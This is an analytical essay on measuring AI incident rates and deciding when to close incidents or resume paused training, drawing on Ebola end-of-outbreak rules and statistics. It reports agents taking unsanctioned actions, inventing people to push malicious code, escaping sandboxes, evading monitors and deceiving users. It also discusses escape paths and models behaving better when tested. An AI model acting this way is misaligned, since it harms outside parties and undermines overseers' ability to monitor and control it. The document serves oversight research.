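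Autonomous vehicles are a rare case where the public can see how much an AI system is used. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues combined the mileage with incidents from the AI Incident Database for December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents was roughly flat, but the number per million miles appeared to fall. The decline was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274) and could easily be chance, but researchers could not have tested for it without the mileage.

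Developers of chatbots and agents know how many sessions they run but rarely publish the figures alongside their incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, linked more of them to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. The count alone can't show whether OpenAI's systems are more dangerous than others or simply have more users and get more press.

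When researchers don't know how much an AI tool is used, they sometimes substitute a publicly available number. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, Abraham and colleagues used the number of "stars" that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub. They gave older stars less weight and adjusted for public interest in the subject. The adjusted risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count of incidents surged, and stayed high for 43 months. The result held when they varied the settings of their statistical model, but that doesn't show that stars are a good measure of use, since a person can give a tool one star whether they make a thousand deepfakes or none.

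### How a better search can double the count

The share of AI incidents that people detect can change faster than the number that occur. In a hypothetical case, a developer's agents complete a million runs each month.

| Month | What changed | True incidents | Share found | Incidents counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Nothing | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| April | The developer improves its monitoring | 100 | 60% | 60 |
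| May | The developer repairs a fault | 50 | 60% | 30 |

The count doubles from 30 to 60 in April because the developer has improved its monitoring, although the true rate is still 1 in 10,000. In May, after a repair has halved the true rate, the count is back at 30, and an outsider might conclude that the system has merely returned to normal. The developer could also have brought the count back to 30 by undoing the improvement to its monitoring. A closing condition based only on the number of incidents therefore gives a developer a reason to search less.

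OpenAI's look-back review had a similar effect when it added incidents to months that had already passed. Public databases have the same problem. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. He had counted 109 for the previous three months. But at least 15 of the newer entries are about Kosovo, because Atherton, an editor at the database, had searched the local press for older cases. He warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs. The newer entries also include a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a failed earthquake alert from 2023, so the total isn't a count of what happened between May and July.

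Press attention has a similar effect. TIME reports that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but attributes part of the rise to greater media interest. The OECD tries to correct for this by measuring incidents as a share of all AI news, and finds that this share has fallen. But the share could also fall without any improvement in safety, for example if journalists wrote twice as many articles about AI company finances.

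Many incidents never reach the press. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered, while developers' internal records are closed to outsiders. *Whose Risks Count?* adds that these databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, attributes much of the underreporting to legal liability. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he argues that a company that carefully documents the harm its system caused may be creating evidence for lawsuits against it.

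New laws will reveal more incidents, but counts from before and after they take effect won't be comparable. McGregor points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports only for the most serious or safety-critical cases. Even so, regulators will learn of some incidents that companies would previously have kept private, and the first years of data could look like a rise in accidents.

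The Californian vehicle data suggests how large the break could be. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most 4 incidents in any month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to the state. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12). Abraham and colleagues sorted the months into phases of risk using each series separately, and the classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. They report 85 months in a period that contains only 74, so the exact figures need some caution, but the mismatch between the two series is too large for this to matter much.

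The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although companies reported at least one collision to the state every month. An official who waited for a month without press reports and then declared the problem over would have been wrong every time.

### Models that change within months

Even perfect reporting would not produce five years of comparable data, because the models keep changing. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and by early September OpenAI was releasing the more capable Astra. Incidents involving Sol are weak evidence of what is normal for Astra. A developer can also change how an existing model behaves by giving it new instructions, tools or safeguards.

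People use each new model differently, too. Customers who once asked a model to write a paragraph may let its successor run for a day with access to their email. A week of use then includes many more chances for something to go wrong, even if the number of users is the same.

AI incidents also tend to come in bursts. Thousands of copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so one trick that gets past its safeguards can cause many incidents as soon as somebody publishes it. Epidemiologists allow for similar bursts in infectious diseases by estimating the usual variation from years of data, but a developer with eight weeks of data may not have seen a single burst.

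### What the UK institute's test rates measure

Testers know how many runs they started, so they at least have a denominator for an incident rate. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers a test in which AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network and allowed them to use the internet. In 10 of 122 runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

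The 8% figure depends heavily on which models AISI tested. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and the other two came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the headline figure would have been 21%. Without Mythos 5 it would have been about 1%.

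The figure for Sol is also very uncertain. One run in 35 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 15%, and that range assumes the runs were independent. But one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. One bad run could therefore make the next more likely, as with an infection.

These rates don't carry over to ordinary use because the conditions were different. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and some prompts wrongly implied there was no legitimate solution. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. OpenAI's ExploitGym experiment suggests that AISI's 8% might fall a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal settings. That would still mean about 800 such runs per million, but nobody knows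 whether that factor applies. The real rate could also be higher than a test suggests, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and customers will give it tasks that no tester thought of.

Comparing two models' rates is more useful than knowing either rate alone. AISI later compared two models on the same simulated scenario, so differences between tasks can't explain a difference in their results. Suppose a new model oversteps its limits in 20% of simulated runs and an older one in 5%. The new model is probably riskier for similar work, but customers won't see a rate of 20%, and the difference in ordinary use may not be fourfold.

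A developer can check a repair the same way, by running an identical test before and after it. But if unsanctioned action occurred in 10 of 122 runs before the repair and 5 of 122 after it, chance could easily explain the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 8% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 550 runs before the repair and 550 after it.

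### Other substitutes for a baseline

Developers could calculate rates from ordinary use, since they can count both incidents and sessions. OpenAI has already published one such rate, the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the denominator should include only the kind of use the rate is meant to measure. Suppose a developer records 12 violations in a million agent sessions and none in 2 million short chats. The overall rate is 4 per million sessions. If the number of chats grows to 5 million, the overall rate falls to 2 per million, even though agents still commit 12 violations per million sessions. The developer should therefore publish a separate rate for agents, along with its definition of a violation. An independent auditor would have to check both, because outsiders can't see the logs.

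The previous model is another possible standard. A developer can randomly assign similar tasks to the old and new models in the same weeks and monitor both in the same way. Changes in press attention, customers or search methods then affect the two models equally. This is probably the best way to find out whether a new model has made things worse. But it can't show that either model is safe, and small increases could add up if each model only has to be about as good as the last.

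Even when two models are monitored equally, monitors may catch a larger share of violations in one than in the other. Suppose monitors detect 10 violations per million sessions for each model, but catch 80% of the old model's violations and only 40% of the new one's. The true rates are then 12.5 per million for the old model and 25 per million for the new one. This is a realistic concern with Astra, which is reportedly hard to monitor.

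Planted events help measure this difference. The developer stages violations in places where real ones could occur, without telling the staff who run the monitoring, and records how many they find. If they find 30 of 100 planted events in March and 60 of 100 in April, the developer can correct the counts in the earlier table by dividing each by that month's detection rate. This gives 30 / 0.3 = 100 true incidents in March and 60 / 0.6 = 100 in April, so the corrected counts show no increase.

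The correction is approximate. With 100 planted events, the true detection rate in March could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%, so the estimate of 100 incidents could be as low as 75 or as high as 140. The estimate will also be too low if the planted events are easier to find than real ones, which is likely when a model hides what it is doing. The developer should vary the events and have somebody outside the monitoring team design them.

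Abraham and colleagues propose expert judgement as another substitute. A panel would use incident reports and knowledge of how people use a system to place a type of harm in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated". They tried this kind of reasoning on autonomous vehicles and identified when Waymo and Cruise had expanded in California and when Cruise had stopped. They concede that this identified changes in the amount of driving, not in the danger per mile. They also made the judgement themselves, with the state's data already in their paper, so it isn't an independent test of what a panel could do. Expert judgement may be unavoidable, but experts will still need a denominator, such as miles driven, to judge how often harm occurs relative to use.

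### When the only acceptable baseline is zero

Someone could object that baselines are irrelevant to the worst events, because the only acceptable number of AI-assisted attacks that kill thousands of people is zero. Health agencies treat a few diseases this way. Smallpox no longer circulates, so one confirmed case would be an emergency, and agencies wouldn't need to compare it with the average of the last five years.

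This is a good rule for raising an alarm but a poor one for ending it. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 50 each year, which is intolerably high, there would be about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. A record of zero catastrophes is therefore compatible with both a safe system and a dangerous one. Abraham and colleagues similarly describe their "no evidenced occurrence" phase as absence of evidence, not evidence of absence.

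A target of zero can also discourage people from reporting. If one recorded event counts as failure, staff have a reason to label events as something else or not to look for them. McGregor argues that aviation's reporting systems work because people know the purpose is to prevent another accident, not to punish whoever reports one.

A developer can keep its limit for catastrophes at zero and still use a baseline for lesser events that might precede them, such as attempts to leave a sandbox or obtain passwords. These events are frequent enough to count, and the developer can plant test events to see how many the monitors miss. A fall in the number of attempts is encouraging but only indirect evidence about catastrophes, because nobody knows how many attempts it takes to produce one.

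## How long without a recurrence is long enough

A developer that has repaired a fault and can count incidents reliably still has to decide how long to watch for another incident. Health agencies make the same decision at the end of an outbreak. They declare an Ebola outbreak over after a fixed period of 42 days without a new case, although they continue heightened surveillance after that.

### The 42-day rule for Ebola

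The rule comes from the World Health Organization (WHO). Forty-two days is twice the longest usual incubation period, the time between infection and the first symptoms. WHO (2026) gives an incubation period of 2 to 21 days for the Bundibugyo virus, the type of Ebola that spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026. If the last known patient infected someone, that person should fall ill within 21 days, and anyone they infected should fall ill within about another 21. *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities* justifies the rule on the grounds that health workers might miss one generation of cases but are unlikely to miss two in a row.

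The 42-day count starts when the last patient tests negative for the second time or, if the patient has died, receives a safe burial. Uganda's last patient left care on 16 July 2026. According to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Uganda begins countdown to end of Ebola outbreak* (2026), a new case, even one from abroad, would have restarted the count. None appeared, so the outbreak officially ended on 27 August. Kenya and Nigeria had both started their own 42-day countdowns by November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

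Uganda had already announced on 28 July that local transmission had stopped. MyJoyOnline's *Uganda declares end to Ebola outbreak after 42 days without a new case* (2026) reports that this announcement followed 42 days without a locally acquired case, whereas the count for the later one began when an imported patient was discharged. The two dates are a month apart because the counts started from different events. A developer that writes "60 quiet days" into a closing condition therefore has to specify when the count starts, for example at the last incident or when the repair is installed.

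Days without a new case count only if people are actively looking for cases. WHO's 2014 explanation of the rule, reproduced by China's disease control agency (China CDC), requires active surveillance throughout because chains of infection can otherwise go undetected. Surveillance also continues after an outbreak is declared over. Guinea began another 90 days of it when its outbreak ended in December 2015 (WHO Regional Office for Africa, *End of Ebola transmission in Guinea*, 2015). Uganda adopted a six-month plan because infected people could still arrive from Congo.

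On 3 October, 37 days after Uganda declared its outbreak over, two people who later tested positive passed through the country's Entebbe airport. *Uganda imposes 21-day quarantine on citizens returning from Congo* (Biryabarema, 2026) reports that one had come from Congo and died after flying on to Kenya. The other had returned to Nigeria, and Swiss and Ugandan officials disagree about where she caught the virus. Neither case proves that Uganda made its declaration too early, because the virus was still spreading across the border. An AI developer could have a similar problem if it repaired one product while the same fault remained in another.

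### How often the all-clear may be wrong

Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*, simulated Ebola outbreaks to estimate the probability that an outbreak is over after the 42 days. They wanted 95% confidence, but in most of their scenarios the probability was below 46%. It fell when health workers missed more cases, because an undetected patient can keep an outbreak going. It also depended heavily on the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. In one set of simulations with a reproduction number of 0.6, reaching 95% took about 72 days from the last patient's first symptoms if health workers had isolated every earlier patient perfectly, and about 107 days if they had isolated nobody.

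The West African epidemic of 2013–2016 gives some support to these doubts. Liberia was first declared free of Ebola in May 2015, but WHO's *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia* (2016) reports that the virus came back twice. Djaafara and colleagues list flare-ups that began 51, 68, 78 and 80 days after declarations. The virus can persist in survivors and spread through sex after they recover, but neither the 42-day rule nor the team's model accounts for this route. All four flare-ups began within the 90 days of extra surveillance. Djaafara and colleagues therefore propose a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last patient's first symptoms and a final one after another 90 days.

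Other researchers think that 42 days is sometimes longer than necessary. *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration* concludes that officials could have declared two past Ebola outbreaks over earlier, but its method doesn't allow for undetected cases. *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* suggests that a shorter wait might have been enough in Likati, Congo, where health workers had traced contacts intensively. Yet just before the outbreak's second case, the same method would have put the probability that it was over at 0.96. That may have been bad luck, or the model's assumptions about how the virus spreads may have been wrong.

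Much of the disagreement is about how many cases go undetected. A short wait is defensible when surveillance is excellent, but even a long wait may not be enough if poor surveillance could miss a recurrence.

Rules for other diseases also differ in which cases count. South Africa declared an outbreak of listeriosis, a bacterial food poisoning, over after three months without a case from the outbreak strain and a return to the earlier overall rate of the disease. This is probably a better model for AI than the Ebola rule because it separates a recurrence from the unrelated cases that normally occur. A developer could require that the fault it repaired cause no further incidents, while accepting a few unrelated ones.

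### Counting runs instead of days

AI incidents have no known incubation period. After OpenAI's repair of 5 July 2026, agents found new ways onto the internet within three days. But 58 days had passed between the first note on the agents' message board and the first attack on an outside company. Doubling these intervals, as the Ebola rule doubles the incubation period, would give a quiet period of 6 or 116 days, and neither figure would be much use to a developer dealing with a different fault.

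Calendar time is also a poor measure because an AI system can't cause a new incident while it is switched off. If a system is paused for six months, it will have no incidents in that time, but nobody will have learned whether the repair works. The alternative is to measure the quiet period in exposure, such as the number of agent runs.

Suppose that each run has the same small probability *p* of causing an incident, and that runs don't affect one another. The chance that one run passes without an incident is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* runs all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the less likely a long quiet stretch becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a stretch of *n* quiet runs would have only a 5% chance:

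(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if a failure does not recur in n runs, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a recurrence, for example, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, 3,000 runs would pass without a recurrence less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero.

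### A worked example

A hypothetical developer runs its agents 100,000 times a day. Before a repair, they caused an average of one incident per 200,000 runs, or one every two days.

After six days without an incident, the agents have made 600,000 runs, and the upper bound is 3/600,000, or 1 in 200,000, which is the old rate. If the repair had done nothing, the developer would have expected three incidents in those six days, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 5%. The developer can therefore reject the idea that the repair did nothing, but can't conclude much more, because a repair that prevented only half of all incidents would still produce six days without one about 22% of the time.

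To show a tenfold reduction, from one incident per 200,000 runs to one per 2 million, the developer needs 3 × 2 million = 6 million runs with no detected incident, which takes 60 days. This assumes its monitors catch every incident. If they catch only half, and 1 in 200,000 is the true original rate, the developer needs twice as many runs, or 120 days. If the original rate was also measured with monitors that miss half of all incidents, 60 days is still enough, because the same error affects the rates before and after the repair.

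The test can allow one incident during the wait if the wait is longer. If the expected number of incidents is *m*, the chance of seeing at most one is e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 4.74. The upper bound is then 4.74/*n* instead of 3/*n*, and the wait needed to show a tenfold reduction grows from 60 days to about 95.

| Reduction to show | Incidents detected during the wait | Share of incidents that monitors catch | Runs needed | Days |
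|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | All | 600,000 | 6 |
| Tenfold | 0 | All | 6 million | 60 |
| Tenfold | 1 | All | 9.5 million | 95 |
| Tenfold | 0 | Half | 12 million | 120 |
| Tenfold | 1 | Half | 19 million | 190 |
| Hundredfold | 0 | All | 60 million | 600 |

A repair has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If it reduces incidents exactly tenfold, about three would still be expected in 6 million runs, and the chance of seeing none in the 60 days is only 5%. With a hundredfold reduction, the chance is about 74%. Anyone who sets a quiet period should calculate these chances first, or they may set a condition that a good repair usually fails.

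Restarting the required quiet period after every incident, as WHO does for Ebola, can make a short requirement easy to meet. If incidents occur at random, averaging one every two days, six quiet days in a row will occur after about 38 days on average, even if the repair did nothing. The developer should therefore judge the repair on every run since it was installed, including those before the latest incident.

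Extending the wait has a similar weakness. Suppose the developer closes the case after 60 days without an incident, but if there has been one, waits until day 95 and closes the case if there hasn't been a second. A system exactly at the limit of 1 in 2 million would pass about 8% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets two chances. The developer can correct for this with slightly longer waits, as long as it sets the whole schedule in advance.

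The original rate is uncertain too. If the developer calculated 1 in 200,000 from five incidents in a million runs, the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 1 in 600,000. At that rate, there would have been about a 37% chance of six days without an incident even if nothing had been repaired.

### Where the calculation breaks

The formula treats every run as a separate piece of evidence, but runs are often related. Many may use the same instructions, or agents may exchange messages, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose the 100,000 daily runs consist of 1,000 groups of 100, and all runs in a group behave the same way. Sixty days without a recurrence then provide 60,000 independent observations, not 6 million. The upper bound is 1 in 20,000, which is a hundred times higher than the developer thinks and higher than the rate before the repair. Real runs will fall somewhere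 between these extremes, so wherever it can, the developer should count groups of related runs, such as those from the same customer or project, instead of individual runs.

People also use a model differently after a restriction. Suppose that only long tasks with internet access cause incidents, and that they made up 10% of runs before the repair. The original incident rate among those tasks was then 1 in 20,000, and showing a tenfold reduction would take 600,000 of them. At 10,000 a day, this takes the same 60 days as before. But if the developer has restricted internet access and only 1,000 such tasks now run each day, it takes 600 days. A developer that counts all runs will still reach 6 million on day 60, but only 60,000 of them will be relevant, a tenth of the number needed. The developer should therefore count only runs in which the incident could recur, and pause the waiting period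 when there are none.

A model may also behave differently when it is observed. Developers usually add monitoring after an incident, and a model like Astra may notice it. If the extra monitoring suppresses the behaviour, a quiet period doesn't show how the model would behave without it. The developer could keep the extra monitoring after closing the incident, or rely partly on checks the model cannot notice, such as a later search of the logs. Staff also tend to be more careful in the weeks after an incident, which can distort the record too.

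Incidents can also go undiscovered for months, as the one involving Australia's Medicare portal did. If a developer's log search typically takes 30 days to find an incident, the last 30 days of a 60-day quiet period may appear free of incidents only because nobody has finished searching those logs. The developer should wait until day 90 before treating all 60 days as quiet.

Developers replace models within months, so a 120-day period without a recurrence could easily outlast the model it was meant to check. Whether the old model's runs still count as evidence for its replacement depends on the repair. If the developer removed a password from a log file, no later model can find it there, and the earlier evidence remains useful. If the developer instead trained the old model to stop using passwords it finds, a new model needs its own evidence. If the repair was to isolate the model, the earlier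 evidence is only partly useful, because a more capable model may find a way through.

### Harm that is too rare to wait for

Waiting can't establish that a very rare catastrophe has become rare enough. If a developer will accept at most one catastrophe per billion runs, it needs 3 billion runs without one. At 100,000 runs a day, this would take about 82 years. The wait would also expose the public to the danger the developer is trying to rule out.

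A developer therefore has to justify closure with knowledge of the cause and tests of the safeguards. It can break the path to the catastrophe into steps that are common enough to measure. For example, an agent might have to try to leave its sandbox, get through the isolation, and then avoid the monitors long enough to do serious damage.

| Step | Highest acceptable rate | Trials needed without a failure |
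|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to leave its sandbox | 1 in 10,000 runs | 30,000 ordinary runs |
| The attempt gets through the isolation | 1 in 1,000 attempts | 3,000 staged attempts |
| The monitors miss the escape | 1 in 100 escapes | 300 staged escapes |

Multiplying the three rates gives a combined rate of 1 in a billion, and estimating them separately takes about 33,000 trials instead of 3 billion. But the multiplication is valid only if each rate still holds after the earlier steps have happened. An agent skilled enough to defeat the isolation may also be good at hiding from monitors. If the monitors miss half of the agents that escape, the combined rate is 1 in 20 million, 50 times the original estimate. The developer should therefore test its monitors on agents that can defeat the isolation, not on a random sample.

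The calculation also covers only the path the developer thought of. An agent that persuades an employee to copy its weights would bypass all three steps. Running more trials on the known path can't reveal such a gap, so outside experts need to look for other paths before anyone relies on the result.

### When adversarial testing can replace waiting

In adversarial testing, people or other AI models deliberately try to make a system fail. This can replace much of the waiting when investigators know what triggered an incident and can reproduce it. Suppose a scenario led to violations in 8% of runs before a repair. By the rule of three, 375 runs of the same scenario without a violation after the repair would show that its violation rate is now below 0.8%, a tenfold reduction. A developer could complete those runs in a day, whereas ordinary use might take months to produce the scenario that often.

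Testing is also better evidence than a quiet period when an incident requires an attacker. The quiet may mean only that nobody skilled has tried, whereas a capable team of testers can learn a lot in a week. The rule of three doesn't apply neatly to their attempts, because the range of methods matters more than the number of tries. A thousand failures with the same trick may be worth little more than one, since a real attacker will look for a different trick.

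Some faults take time to appear. An agent first reached the internet through OpenAI's shared server two weeks after the first note appeared there, and later agents could build on what earlier ones had found. A test that starts with a clean server and ends after a day would probably miss this. Testers can speed this up by planting old messages and credentials, but only if they already suspect that these matter. Otherwise the test has to run for at least as long as the original incident took to develop.

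Testing can't replace waiting when investigators don't know the cause, because they don't know what to test. The same is true if they think they know the cause but can't reproduce the incident on the unrepaired system. A clean test after the repair then means very little, since the test was also clean before it. Testing is also a poor substitute when a model can recognise a test, or when the danger comes from what millions of customers will ask a system to do. In these cases the developer needs a period of ordinary use without a recurrence, starting with a limited number of users if a recurrence could do serious harm.

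## Restarting paused training

A developer that has paused training can't treat a period without incidents as evidence that it is safe to restart, because a paused run can't cause an incident. Instead, it has to test the repaired environment with attacks, try smaller runs, or argue that the next run will be safer. GovAI's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that when a model fails a set of tests, its developer should pause certain work, other developers should pause related work, and all of them should resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone when to stop and when to resume, and no outsider is known to have approved a restart beforehand.

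| Pause | What stopped | Published condition for resuming | Published evidence | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use the internet | Each workload is safe to resume under new controls | A description of the controls, on 18 August | One workload at a time |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | None known | The same description | After two weeks |
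| OpenAI, summer | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | "More evidence of alignment" | No known results from the smaller runs | 28 August |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | Results of attacks by AI agents, on 23 October | 1 October |
| Anthropic, July and August | Some training and some hacking tests | None known | An account of its changes, on 31 August | After several weeks, with some work still on hold |

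### Clearing OpenAI's work piece by piece

OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face and began with inference (running a model rather than training it). OpenAI said on 18 August that it had soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each workload (a training job, test or experiment) to decide whether it could resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. Many Astra workloads were still waiting because OpenAI applied its strictest controls to them.

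OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first. This order makes sense because a pause on all tool use also stops the tests that could justify ending the pause.

One of the new requirements is close to something an outsider could test. OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into a single workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. A tester could take control of each service in turn and try to reach the internet from it. But in August OpenAI had only "started implementing" its new requirements, and in September a fault in one service let a model reach the internet. Either the requirement didn't yet cover that service or it failed there.

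Clearing workloads individually also allows small errors to add up. Suppose that after a developer's checks, each of 200 workloads still has a 1% chance of containing a hidden route to the internet. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one workload has such a route is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. To reduce that to 5%, the checks could leave a route in only about 1 workload in 3,900. Workloads that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when the agents in July exchanged messages through a shared server, so a developer also has to clear the shared services.

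### Two weeks, then "more evidence of alignment"

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said by 30 July that the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The 18 August post described a two-week pause but gave no start or end date.

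During those two weeks, OpenAI strengthened and attacked its research environments and extended its monitoring. A developer can finish these tasks without achieving the result it wanted. An outsider can't tell whether the pause ended because the environments had passed a test or because two weeks seemed long enough.

The largest run stayed on hold while smaller training runs and tests continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. OpenAI wanted to assess the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that models act as their developers intend. It restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after the post. It had not said how much evidence would be enough.

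Developers can use smaller training runs to set a much more precise condition for restarting. For example, a model might break its limits in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of tasks across three runs, each using twice the computation of the one before. If the trend continues, a run eight times larger than the last would reach 3.2%. A developer could agree to restart only if the predicted rate is below 1%, and to stop again if the actual rate exceeds the prediction. This method would still miss behaviour that appears only in larger runs, such as attacks that smaller models lack the skill to attempt.

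Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was more deceptive about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. Before releasing any resulting model, it could require the model to match GPT-6 Astra on both points in the same tests.

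An earlier and much smaller pause ended for reasons more clearly connected to its cause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

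### The pause of 20 September

A misconfigured DNS resolver, the service that looks up internet addresses, left the gap in network isolation that led to the second pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the research model used the resolver to reach an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September. The correct date is almost certainly 20 September, because OpenAI's post, which The Tribune quotes, says that training resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began.

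The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. To test its defences, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Agents left their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with other agents from which OpenAI had isolated them. OpenAI had kept some outside connections after July for services such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services.

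One weakness was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's programmers had fixed the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. An AI developer checking its repairs should therefore examine the software it is running, since that software may not include a fix already made in the source code.

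The exercise was meant to find these weaknesses, so they don't show that OpenAI restarted too early. It is harder to determine what result OpenAI considered good enough. OpenAI reported that the agents had found no way to get online that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. That doesn't rule out a difficult route that the monitors miss or an easy one that they catch.

In the same announcement, OpenAI set a much stricter standard. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes it as saying that the company must "always be able to prevent" a frontier model from gaining unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet. Suppose testers find 12 routes to the live internet. Monitors catch the agents on nine, and the other three take several days of skilled work to find. The company has met the first standard but not the second. If it closes all 12 routes, it needs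 another round of attacks to learn whether it has met the second.

OpenAI does not appear to have published either standard before the testing. It may have used one internally, but outsiders can't tell whether it set a condition in advance or described its findings favourably afterwards. The public account did not appear until 22 days after the restart.

OpenAI resumed training in a different form. It cut frontier training off from the live internet and built an "offline world" of stored web pages in which models can practise browsing. This lowered the risk of restarting but added a restriction that needs its own condition for being lifted. OpenAI intends to keep models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not say what those safeguards would look like.

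### Who checked OpenAI's evidence

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. They said they had not verified the company's fixes.

OpenAI had no broader arrangement for outside assessment when it restarted training. It was still finalising contracts with assessors on 9 October, according to a statement in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, more than six weeks after the restart.

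These agreements could make later restarts easier to judge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz describes Apollo's plan to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and adversarial attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
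4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, which these terms don't provide.

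### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic paused some of its training after two incidents that became public in late July. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, said the company had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which models practise tasks. Some of this work stayed on hold after most of it had resumed.

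Like OpenAI, Anthropic treated riskier work differently, so not all work had to wait until the company solved the hardest problem. But a partial restart can make it easy to forget the work that is still paused. A developer could publish a list of that work, with a condition for restarting each item and a date for reviewing it. Anthropic is not known to have published such a list, or the tests that the resumed work had to pass.

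### What a safety case for a training run must contain

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed a more systematic method. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it, as well as to deploy.

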